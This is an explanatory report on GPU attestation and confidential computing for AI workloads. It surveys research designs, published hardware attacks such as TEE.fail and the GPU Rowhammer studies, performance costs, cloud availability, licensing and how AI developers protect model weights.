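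Operators also need evidence about the rest of the server. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* cites OCP's Project Cerberus as an example of a root of trust for a whole machine. Such a component checks the machine's firmware and may collect measurements from its devices, so a verifier can get them all from one place.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) addresses what happens after a device has proved its state. It comes from PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCIe standard. Normally a CVM doesn't let any device touch its private memory, so encrypted data has to pass through a bounce buffer outside it. With TDISP, the CVM can admit a device it trusts:

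1. Trusted firmware on the host asks the device to lock its configuration.
2. The CVM obtains the device's attestation evidence and a description of the locked configuration.
3. If it accepts both, the CVM tells the device to start.
4. The device can then read and write the CVM's private memory directly, over an encrypted PCIe link.
5. If someone changes the locked configuration, the device leaves its running state and loses this access.

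An accelerator could use Caliptra to measure its firmware and SPDM to carry the signed report. A S.A.F.E. review would give the operator an independent reason to trust the reported version, and TDISP would let the CVM admit the chip. The CPU, the accelerator and the operating system must all support TDISP, which slows its adoption. Gu and colleagues list this kind of direct access among the features that were disabled or unavailable on their H100 test machine.

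### Designs from research

Academic researchers worked on confidential computing for accelerators before NVIDIA sold it. Their main obstacle was that they couldn't change commercial GPUs.

Graviton, which Volos and colleagues proposed in 2018, required changes to the GPU's command processor, the part that receives work from the driver. The command processor would control access to GPU memory, so that even a malicious driver couldn't read another program's data. NVIDIA's hardware was closed, so the researchers could only emulate their design. Nobody sold a GPU with Graviton, but NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs also enforce protection on the GPU instead of trusting the host.

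HIX (2019) left the GPU unchanged but required new hardware to connect it to the CPU. Gu and colleagues note that it didn't protect against physical attacks on the PCIe connection or GPU memory.

SAGE, published by Ivanov and colleagues in 2023, needed no new hardware on the GPU. A small program ran in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the CPU, and sent the GPU a random challenge. The GPU had to compute a checksum over the code it was running, and the enclave accepted the answer only if

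*checksum* is correct and *response time* ≤ *limit*

The time limit matters because altered code could try to calculate the checksum the genuine code would give. The researchers designed the calculation to keep the GPU fully busy, so this extra work would make the answer late.

SAGE can establish trust in a GPU that has no secret key. But its time limit has to be set for the exact GPU model, and an attacker might beat it with a faster chip or a more efficient version of the calculation. A unique key in the silicon gives a verifier stronger evidence and identifies the device. Once NVIDIA had built such keys into its GPUs, cloud providers had little reason to adopt SAGE, though it could still be useful for older hardware.

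Researchers had more freedom with the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, because Graphcore took part in the work. In 2023, Vaswani and colleagues described trusted extensions for the IPU, including a hardware root of trust that could attest the chip and circuits that decrypted data entering it and encrypted data leaving it. Unlike NVIDIA's system, the design didn't need a CVM on the host. Data owners could encrypt their data for the IPU directly, so the CPU never had to handle it unencrypted.

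That means customers no longer have to trust a large amount of software, including the CPU's protections and the operating system inside the CVM. But developers need special tools to prepare a program so that an untrusted host can pass its encrypted data to the chip correctly. NVIDIA's approach lets customers run existing programs without changes, which probably helped it spread. Graphcore built experimental support into its GC200 chip, but the extensions don't appear to have become a widely available product.

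## When can a compromised machine still pass the checks?

A compromised machine can pass attestation if the signing keys are no longer secret, the approved code has a serious flaw, something important changes after the GPU takes its measurements, or those measurements miss something the attacker controls. Researchers have demonstrated each of these failures on real hardware.

The remedy depends on which assumption failed. A firmware update can fix a flaw in approved code, for example, but it won't stop someone who has attached a probe to the memory wiring.

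### Genuine GPU evidence with a forged CPU report

In October 2025 researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU protections that confidential GPU computing depends on. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is any area, such as a CVM, that a processor protects from the rest of the machine. The attack requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *TEE.fail*, a poster for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers built their device from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

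The device sits between the CPU and its memory and records the encrypted data that passes between them. On these server CPUs, the encryption is deterministic. For a key *K*, a memory address *a* and some data *x*, the CPU stores

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *x*)

and nothing random enters the calculation. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, it therefore stores the same *c* both times. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt *c* but can recognize repeated values, and in some calculations the pattern of repeats reveals a secret. Intel's older protection for PCs didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change was meant to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

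The researchers used this weakness to recover the key that vouches for a fully updated Intel machine's attestation reports. Intel's attestation system gave the machine the status "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign a report for any software, including software with no protection, and the report would look like one from a genuine CVM.

Researchers tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software containers in confidential virtual machines. They took NVIDIA attestation evidence from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection from a trusted execution environment.

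The GPU's report was valid, but it doesn't identify the CVM that uses the GPU. Linking the two depends on the CPU's report to show that the CVM's software is genuine, and the researchers could forge the CPU's report.

Adding the confidential VM's identity to the GPU's report wouldn't solve the whole problem. An attacker could connect a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and forge a CPU report for that machine. The GPU's report of the connection would be accurate, but the attacker could read the virtual machine's memory, including the session keys it shares with the GPU. Nothing in NVIDIA's public descriptions suggests that the GPU checks whether the connected machine is protected, so the customer can verify this only through the CPU's report.

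The attacker also doesn't need access to the customer's server. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign reports for impostors elsewhere. A key service that accepts any machine with valid CPU and GPU evidence might then give an impostor the key to a model's weights. The attacker would still have to connect the customer to the impostor, for instance through a diversion attack.

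That step is easy on an open network, where anyone can contribute a machine that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues broke the guarantees of two such cryptocurrency systems, BuilderNet and Secret Network. Researchers had already attacked Secret Network's test network with WireTap, a related attack on older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap also needed less than $1,000 of hardware and produced a signing key in under 45 minutes.

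AMD's CPUs have a similar weakness. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. These processors can hide a CVM's encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone reading the wires that carry it.

### Why the CPU makers won't fix it

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the platforms concerned as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. Intel says the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

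Both companies designed these protections for data centers, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. This is reasonable for customers who trust a large cloud provider's guards and technicians, but it is a poor fit for open networks, whose users rely on attestation because they don't trust the operators.

NVIDIA's threat model for its GPUs includes physical access to the host, but Intel and AMD don't promise to protect a confidential virtual machine's memory from a physical probe. That memory holds a copy of the session keys used to encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU, so the combined system can resist physical attacks no better than the CPU does.

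Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to the CPU's internal instructions) can alter the memory encryption in existing chips. Users of TEEs have therefore started to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two methods, and several cryptocurrency projects are now adopting both. Users can require proof that the hardware is in a secure cloud data center, or accept only specific CPUs known to be in safe places.

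A cloud provider could sign a list of its CPUs' identifiers, and the verifier could check that the identifier in a CPU's report is on the list. If an attacker signed a report with a key from their own server, the report would trace to a CPU that isn't listed. This stops attackers who use their own servers, but not a dishonest technician at the provider. The provider would also have to remove each CPU from the list before selling it or sending it away for repair. Customers would therefore still have to trust the provider's physical security, which many had hoped to avoid.

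### Approved code with flaws

Firmware can match NVIDIA's published hashes and still contain a flaw like the one researchers exploited in Booter. Outsiders can't inspect most of the firmware.

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well an H100 hides its internal state from the host. On an ordinary server, a host administrator can use the PCIe connection to read and change many of the GPU's registers, which are small storage locations that control the chip or show its status. CC mode turns on a firewall that should block most of this access.

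The researchers read the GPU's whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. They did this with CC mode off and again with it on:

| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall works for most registers. It also makes the remaining ones harder to study, because reading a zero could mean either that a register is protected or that no register exists there.

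The 1,042 fields that still returned values may be harmless. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it doesn't publish what each one does. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain the exposed registers and why they are needed. The experiment didn't show that any of these registers reveals a customer's data. It tested only reading, so it doesn't show whether the host can change them.

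The researchers also looked for leaks in six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU.

| Traffic | What remained exposed | What a malicious host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Queue positions, sequence numbers and other header data | Track commands, or reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time each transfer took | Estimate the size of a transfer |
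| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves after each fault | Notice that a fault occurred, a low risk |
| Unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share | Some command queues and completion signals for SEC2 | Try to redirect commands, though SEC2's signature check may prevent this |
| Wiping of GPU memory | The commands, which the driver signs but doesn't encrypt, and the completion signals | See when wiping happens, or tamper with the completion signal |
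| CUDA programs | Not established, because the software is closed source | Not established |

The most significant leak is in the commands between the driver and the GSP, because NVIDIA encrypts each command's content but leaves its header readable. A malicious host can see when the driver sends a command and when the GSP answers. It could also change the pointers that show which command comes next. Gu and colleagues say this may partly undermine the integrity of the GPU's work, although the host can't write its own commands without the session key.

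The timing leak is less precise. The researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host could use this difference to estimate how much data was moving, but not to read the data.

None of these findings exposed a model's weights or a user's questions. The researchers conclude that NVIDIA protects most large transfers and that the remaining leaks could reveal what kind of work the GPU is doing. That may matter to a company that keeps its pattern of use secret, but an outdated driver is probably a bigger risk for most customers.

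Attestation can't detect these leaks because they come from genuine NVIDIA software working as written. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the headers and making transfer times less informative, for example by adding random delays. Customers can't make these changes themselves and must wait for NVIDIA to release a corrected version, which they can then pin. The tests covered a single H100 with drivers 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, so later releases may behave differently.

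Flaws on the CPU's side can do more damage, because the CVM holds the customer's data before it reaches the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's CVM protections. The two companies can fix many of these with firmware or microcode updates. The CPU's attestation evidence shows whether a machine has the updates, so a customer's policy can reject a CPU that lacks one, but this wouldn't help against TEE.fail.

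### Memory that changes after the check

A GPU's memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. A program that accesses one row often enough can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, allows a program to change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have known about it in CPU memory for more than a decade, and a group at the University of Toronto has now published three attacks on NVIDIA GPUs.

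Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an RTX A6000, an Ampere workstation card with a type of memory called GDDR6. They found only eight bits that they could flip, but one was enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, a five-bit exponent *E* and a ten-bit fraction *m*:

*weight* = ± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and overwhelms the values around it.

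One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The average accuracy of five models fell from 71.26% to 0.08%. Flips in the fraction made almost no difference. The reported figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour.

This attack works only if the attacker's program shares the GPU with the victim's, error correction is off, and the victim's software reuses freed memory in a predictable way. CC mode prevents this version of the attack because it gives the whole GPU to one customer's CVM.

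*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same effect for a much more powerful attack, again on an A6000 with error correction off. The attack altered the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can use, so that an ordinary program could read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and copy the weights of a language model.

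They also changed a single branch (a point where a program chooses what to do next) in NVIDIA's cuBLAS math library while it was in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights did not change, so an operator who checked them again, even in memory, would have found nothing wrong.

Finally, Lin and colleagues used the GPU to take over the host. NVIDIA's driver trusted some data that the GPU could write, and they gained full administrator rights by corrupting it. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU wrote only to memory it was allowed to use. One untrusted program could therefore take over the whole machine even if the customer shares the GPU with nobody. They recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. They told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its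 existing security notice on Rowhammer.

### The defeat of error correction

NVIDIA's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. This determines what happens when bits flip:

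- After one flip, the original is the nearest valid pattern, so the GPU restores it.
- After two flips, the GPU can tell that the data is wrong but not which bits to change, so it reports an error and stops.
- After three flips, the data may be only one bit away from a different valid pattern. The GPU then "corrects" a fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

The earlier attacks produced so few flips that ECC stopped them. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to produce many more. They tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off:

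| Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 |
| A4500 | 75,024 |
| A5000 | 377,552 |
| A6000 | 114,488 |

Earlier attacks on the A6000 produced between 16 and 758 bit flips per gigabyte. At these rates, two or three flips sometimes fall close enough together to defeat error correction.

The researchers then turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000 because the company that rented them the other cards didn't allow it. In four sections of the card's memory, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect.

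Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The researchers could cause about one error an hour. Using a published average of 18 minutes to restore a cloud server, they estimate that an attacker could keep the machine out of service 22.7% of the time.

With ECC on, the same errors also gave an ordinary program administrator rights on the host. Preparation took four days, but the attack itself took less than two minutes. With the undetected error, the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. The researchers could also use 26 of the 94 detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one. They took over the host this way only with the IOMMU off.

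ECC is still worth having, because it turned an attack that took about a minute on the A6000 into one that took days. But *GPUHammer* measured slowdowns of 3% to 10% in AI programs with ECC on, and ECC uses about 6% of the memory. Some operators leave it off for these reasons. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The researchers were due to publish their code on November 15, which would make the attack much easier to repeat. OSG (2026), a group that shares computing power for research, tells its members to confirm that both ECC and the IOMMU are on, and warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve a hardware problem.

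These settings reduce the risk on the affected cards but don't remove it, as the undetected error showed. The safest policy is to keep untrusted programs off these cards. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may indicate an attack in progress, but the GPU's count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A lasting fix needs better hardware, such as memory that counts how often each row is used and refreshes the neighboring rows in time to prevent errors.

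### Data center GPUs

As of early December 2026, no published Rowhammer attack has succeeded on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in the H100 and B200. GPUHammer reports no bit flips on the A100, and GPUThor reports none on the A30; both are older data center GPUs with HBM. The researchers also found none on several newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40.

This is encouraging, but neither study tested an H100 or a Blackwell GPU. The HBM in these newer chips corrects single errors internally, which makes an attack harder but could hide early signs of vulnerability. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's July 2025 security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. Attack methods are also improving quickly. On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had a year earlier, so a card that resists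 current attacks may still be vulnerable to later ones.

Attestation wouldn't reveal any of these attacks, because they changed model weights, page tables and library code, which the GPU doesn't measure. The machine would still pass if the check were repeated every minute. The main claims in an NRAS token also don't show whether ECC is on, so operators have to check that setting separately.

The GSP's main program, which is part of the GPU's firmware, runs from GPU memory, and the GPU checks it only while loading it. A flipped bit could in principle change the program afterwards, although none of the three attacks did this.

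### Parts that the GPU doesn't measure

The simplest way to pass GPU attestation with a compromised machine is to compromise something other than the GPU, such as the BMC, because the GPU's report would still show nothing wrong. CC mode should keep an intruder in the BMC from reading the model or its users' data, but without it they could read both.

Gu and colleagues explain that CVMs treat network cards and disks as untrusted, so software in the CVM has to encrypt data before sending it out. A compromised card can then delay or discard the data but not read it. Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker who controls such a card can change a model in memory if CC mode and certain other protections are off.

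Model files need their own check even in CC mode. An intruder who can write to the company's storage could replace the weights before the CVM loads them, and the GPU would run the altered model normally. The program that loads the model should verify the developer's signature on the weights. The CPU's attestation can show that this program is genuine, which gives a remote customer some reason to believe that the check took place. But checking the signature won't detect a weakness that the developer's training put into the model.

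### What GPU attestation detects

The table assumes that the verifier checks the nonce, the certificates and every measurement, and that no separate list of approved versions exists.

| Attack | Access needed | Does GPU attestation detect it? | Other control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off another device as an NVIDIA GPU | Control of the host | Yes, the device has no valid certificate | Purchase and delivery checks |
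| Running altered GPU firmware | Administrator rights and a way past secure boot | Yes, unless the flaw also lets the attacker falsify the measurements | Secure boot |
| Installing an old signed VBIOS with a known flaw | Administrator rights or the BMC's credentials | No, but the report shows the version | A pinned list, rollback protection |
| Exploiting an unknown flaw in signed firmware | Depends on the flaw | No | Independent review, prompt updates |
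| Forging the CPU's report with a key from TEE.fail | Physical access to one server, which can be the attacker's own | No | Proof of location, a list of accepted CPUs |
| Relaying genuine evidence over attested TLS | A position on the network and, for many designs, the server's private key | No | Evidence tied to the finished connection |
| Watching command headers and transfer times | Control of the host | No | Changes to NVIDIA's driver and firmware |
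| GPUHammer | A program on a shared GPU with ECC off | No | ECC, a separate GPU for each customer |
| GPUBreach | Any program on an affected GPU with ECC off | No | ECC, keeping untrusted programs off the GPU |
| GPUThor | Any program on an affected GPU, even with ECC on | No | Keeping untrusted programs off the GPU; the IOMMU and error monitoring help |
| Replacing the kernel driver | Administrator rights on the host or in the CVM | No | Secure boot, confirmed by the CPU's report |
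| Taking over the BMC or a network card | A stolen login or an unpatched flaw | No | Separate attestation of these parts, an isolated management network, CC mode |
| Replacing the weights file | Write access to storage | No | A signature check by attested software |
| Editing the weights in memory from the BMC or a DPU | Control of either device, with protections off | No | CC mode, the IOMMU |

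## What does attestation cost, and who uses it?

Attestation adds little overhead, because a server completes the check and then runs its workload at normal speed. Most of the slowdowns attributed to it come from confidential computing (CC mode), which encrypts traffic for as long as the workload runs. Some GPUs can be attested with CC mode off, so an operator may be able to run the check without the slowdown from encryption.

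### The cost of the check

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as a check that typically happens once, at start-up, and doesn't delay individual requests. NVIDIA doesn't say how long it takes. If it took 30 seconds once a day, and the server did nothing else meanwhile, a fleet of 1,000 GPUs would lose 0.035% of its time, equivalent to about a third of one GPU. If CC mode slowed the same fleet by 3%, the loss would be equivalent to 30 GPUs.

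The check needs little network capacity, but an outage at NVIDIA may stop a healthy server from starting work if the operator has no cached data.

Staff time probably costs more than machine time. Staff have to maintain the approved list, replace versions whose certificates are about to expire and investigate failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs, the three-week firmware rollout used 75 GPU-days, as much as seven months of daily 30-second checks. However, a careful operator would install most of those updates even without attestation.

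According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, confidential virtual machines (CVMs) take longer to start if they have a lot of memory, and remote logins to them are slower. Those that use TDX, Intel's technology for CVMs, also take longer to shut down.

### What CC mode costs on Blackwell

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers see confidential computing as having low overhead. They ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200 GPUs, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once in a CVM with CC mode on.

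| Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified serving software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% less output |
| One GPU, corrected software, 72-billion-parameter model | Usually under 1% less output |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, same model, long answers | About 3% less output |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short answers | 14% less output |
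| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit, 41-billion-parameter model | Each step takes 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit, same model | Each step takes 24% longer |

CC mode hardly affects the GPU's calculation speed, power use or memory (it reserves 700 MB of 183 GB). The slowdown occurs when data or commands move between chips.

Each command that the CPU sends to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with CC mode on. For one step of text generation, which produces one token for each user, the delay is therefore roughly

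*added time* = *number of commands* × 12 µs

In a test of a 9-billion-parameter model with vLLM, a common model-serving program, each step needed about 185 commands. The formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured 2.3. A step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay cut output by a third. The delay matters less when the GPU serves many users at once, because each step then takes longer anyway.

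Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending it as one, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, CC mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 4% longer with one.

The 34–39% loss comes instead from how the serving program copies new tokens back to the CPU after each step. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in CC mode the program waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss. But they measured the "before" and "after" figures in the table on different models. Some of the improvement may come from that difference, because a larger model takes longer over each step, so the same delay would be a smaller share of its running time. Even with the separate thread, the worst of ten combinations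 of prompt and answer length lost 6.5%.

Encrypting NVLink, the connection between GPUs, also slows models that span several of them. Encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by 10–18% and made small ones take about four times as long. Reading a prompt requires large exchanges between the GPUs, while writing an answer one token at a time requires small ones that overlap with other work. Requests with long prompts and short answers therefore slow down most. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the performance loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, and repeated runs put the 1.1% figure nearer 3%.

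The loss also depends on how operators divide the model between GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For another model, whose GPUs didn't share that calculation, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%.

Training has a high overhead because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step, and software can't remove the encryption. These figures cover only one server. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but CC mode blocked this on the test system, so the data would have to pass through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, so their overhead could be far above 13%.

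### Two other sets of measurements

NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra (B300) GPUs. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached it. The performance losses ranged from 1% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%, which is still modest and consistent with the independent results for well-configured software.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 rented from Microsoft Azure. Throughput fell by between 4.4% and 7.5% on Llama2 7B, a small and by then old model. As on Blackwell, the loss shrank as the GPU processed more requests together.

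The researchers, from ETH Zurich, also ran the model on Intel CPUs without a GPU. When handling one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests, or with longer prompts. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware. The result may help a company with a small model and few users, but it doesn't apply to the large models that most AI services run.

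Confidential computing can slow transfers between servers, which matters to customers who need several. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfers between confidential H100 machines reached only 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones.

### Where customers can rent attestable GPUs

Some of the 2025 study's statements about availability are out of date. It reported that only Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with CC mode in production, and that no cloud offered CC mode on NVIDIA's B100, a Blackwell GPU. It also said that NVLink traffic was unprotected on the hardware then in use. Customers can now rent several Blackwell models with CC mode, and NVIDIA supports up to eight B200s or B300s in one CVM, connected by encrypted NVLink. In August 2025 it supported only one B200 per CVM.

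Azure's H100 machines became generally available in September 2024 (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*). Google Cloud followed with H100s in July 2025 and added a smaller Blackwell GPU in August 2026. Two smaller providers, Verda and io.net, document their own offers, io.net in *Confidential Compute Attestation*.

| Provider | GPU | Configuration | CPU protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | H100 | Machines for small and medium models; two regions at launch | AMD's CVM technology |
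| Google Cloud | H100 | One GPU; three zones | Intel TDX |
| Google Cloud | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | One GPU; 36 zones | AMD SEV |
| Verda | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | One GPU | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Verda | B200 and B300 | Several GPUs | AMD SEV-SNP |
| io.net | H200 | Not established | Not established |

Google's wider choice of zones comes with a weaker CPU protection, AMD SEV. SEV encrypts a virtual machine's memory but lacks the defenses in its successor, SEV-SNP, against a host that alters or replays that memory.

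Google's H100 machines are also harder to get. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can rent them only as spot capacity, which Google can take back, or through a scheme that starts them when capacity becomes available. Neither of Google's confidential GPU machine types can form a cluster, which rules out large training runs.

Customers who don't want Google to verify its own machines have some alternatives. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel's attestation service can check Confidential Space, Google's environment for organizations that want to pool data without showing it to each other. Confidential Space now also supports Hopper GPUs.

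The virtual machine attestation from AWS also covers machines with GPUs, but the company's announcement doesn't mention a report from the GPU itself.

### What NVIDIA's license requires

The software for attesting an NVIDIA GPU is free for development, but NVIDIA (2026) requires a paid enterprise license for commercial use. The price is in each customer's order form, so the public terms don't show how much attestation adds to the cost of a GPU.

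NVIDIA defines the licensed product as its attestation software and services used with its data center driver and CUDA toolkit. The definition doesn't mention CC mode, so a company that only wants to check its GPUs' firmware may need the license too, although NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service offers such checks for free on newer GPUs. NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* states a narrower requirement, which applies before a company offers the software as part of a paid service. An operator who uses the software only internally should ask NVIDIA which reading applies.

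Licensed companies must keep usage records for at least three years after their subscription and let NVIDIA audit them, normally no more than once a year. Other terms protect the companies' customers. A provider that caches NVIDIA's results must publish how often it does so and promptly pass on news of any revocation. It also can't stop its customers from using NVIDIA's attestation services directly.

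### What AI developers say they do

In May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for GPUs that can cryptographically prove their authenticity and integrity. OpenAI wanted model weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and each GPU to have its own identity so that developers could encrypt weights for particular chips. It said this technology still needed research and investment.

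A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* described security measures it already had, including approval by several people before anyone gets access to weights, private network links to storage, and limits on outgoing data. The post doesn't say that OpenAI attests its GPUs. NVIDIA has since built much of what OpenAI asked for, but OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses these features.

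In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a design in which servers would decrypt users' data and the model's weights only inside a trusted environment that could prove which code it was running. It was research, not an announcement that Claude ran on such a system. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so checking NVIDIA GPUs alone would protect only part of its work.

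Apple has publicly gone furthest in using attestation. In 2024, it launched Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models.

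Two parts of Apple's design address weaknesses in ordinary GPU attestation. Apple keeps a permanent, verifiable list of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system, which should defeat attackers who use keys taken from their own servers, as in TEE.fail. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, so that one dishonest or compromised supplier can't defeat attestation alone.

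NVIDIA says its GPUs are "now used" in the system, but Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. The June statement therefore doesn't prove that every protection is in place today. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies haven't disclosed the system's capacity or the Google Cloud regions it uses.

| Developer | What it has described | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPU attestation and weights encrypted for particular GPUs | A proposal from 2024 |
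| Anthropic | Confidential inference for weights and users' data | A research design from 2025 |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs | In use, with protections phased in during 2026 |
| Google | Private AI Compute on TPUs | In use, but Google checks the TPUs itself |
| Meta | Private Processing for WhatsApp | In use |
| SpaceXAI | Protection of weights on customers' premises | In use, according to NVIDIA |

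Most of the deployed systems protect users' data during inference. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that Google is extending its system with protected storage that persists between requests and works across a user's devices.

SpaceXAI's case is different because the developer is protecting its weights from the customer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names SpaceXAI and Dell as users of CC mode on Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites. A developer has a strong reason to require attestation there because someone else controls the building and the host. In its own data centers, it may decide that guards and access controls are enough.

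None of these developers has publicly described a frontier training run in which every accelerator had to pass attestation.

### Security levels and government guidance

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states' highest-priority operations at level 5. The report recommends confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs, but acknowledges that this is harder to introduce than its other priority measures.

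Firmware attestation supports this recommendation because a key service can withhold weights from a GPU with altered or outdated firmware. This helps most against remote intruders and dishonest administrators. It is much weaker against a state that can get physical access to servers, so passing attestation isn't enough to establish level 5.

US government guidance is less specific. In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), with other American and allied agencies, published *AI Data Security*, which advises organizations to use trusted computing infrastructure and process sensitive data in secure enclaves. The advice is not legally binding. An operator could use GPU attestation to show that it follows the advice, but the guidance doesn't specify which firmware to check or how often.

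### Proving where a chip is

US policymakers also want to know whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to countries such as China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the government to explore the same idea.

An ordinary attestation report doesn't contain a location, but the time a chip takes to answer can limit how far away it is. If a trusted server sends a nonce and gets the signed answer back after *t* seconds, then

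*distance* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. After 100 milliseconds the limit is 15,000 km, which rules out little of the world. The time includes network delays and the chip's own work on the signature, so the method needs nearby servers and fast answers.

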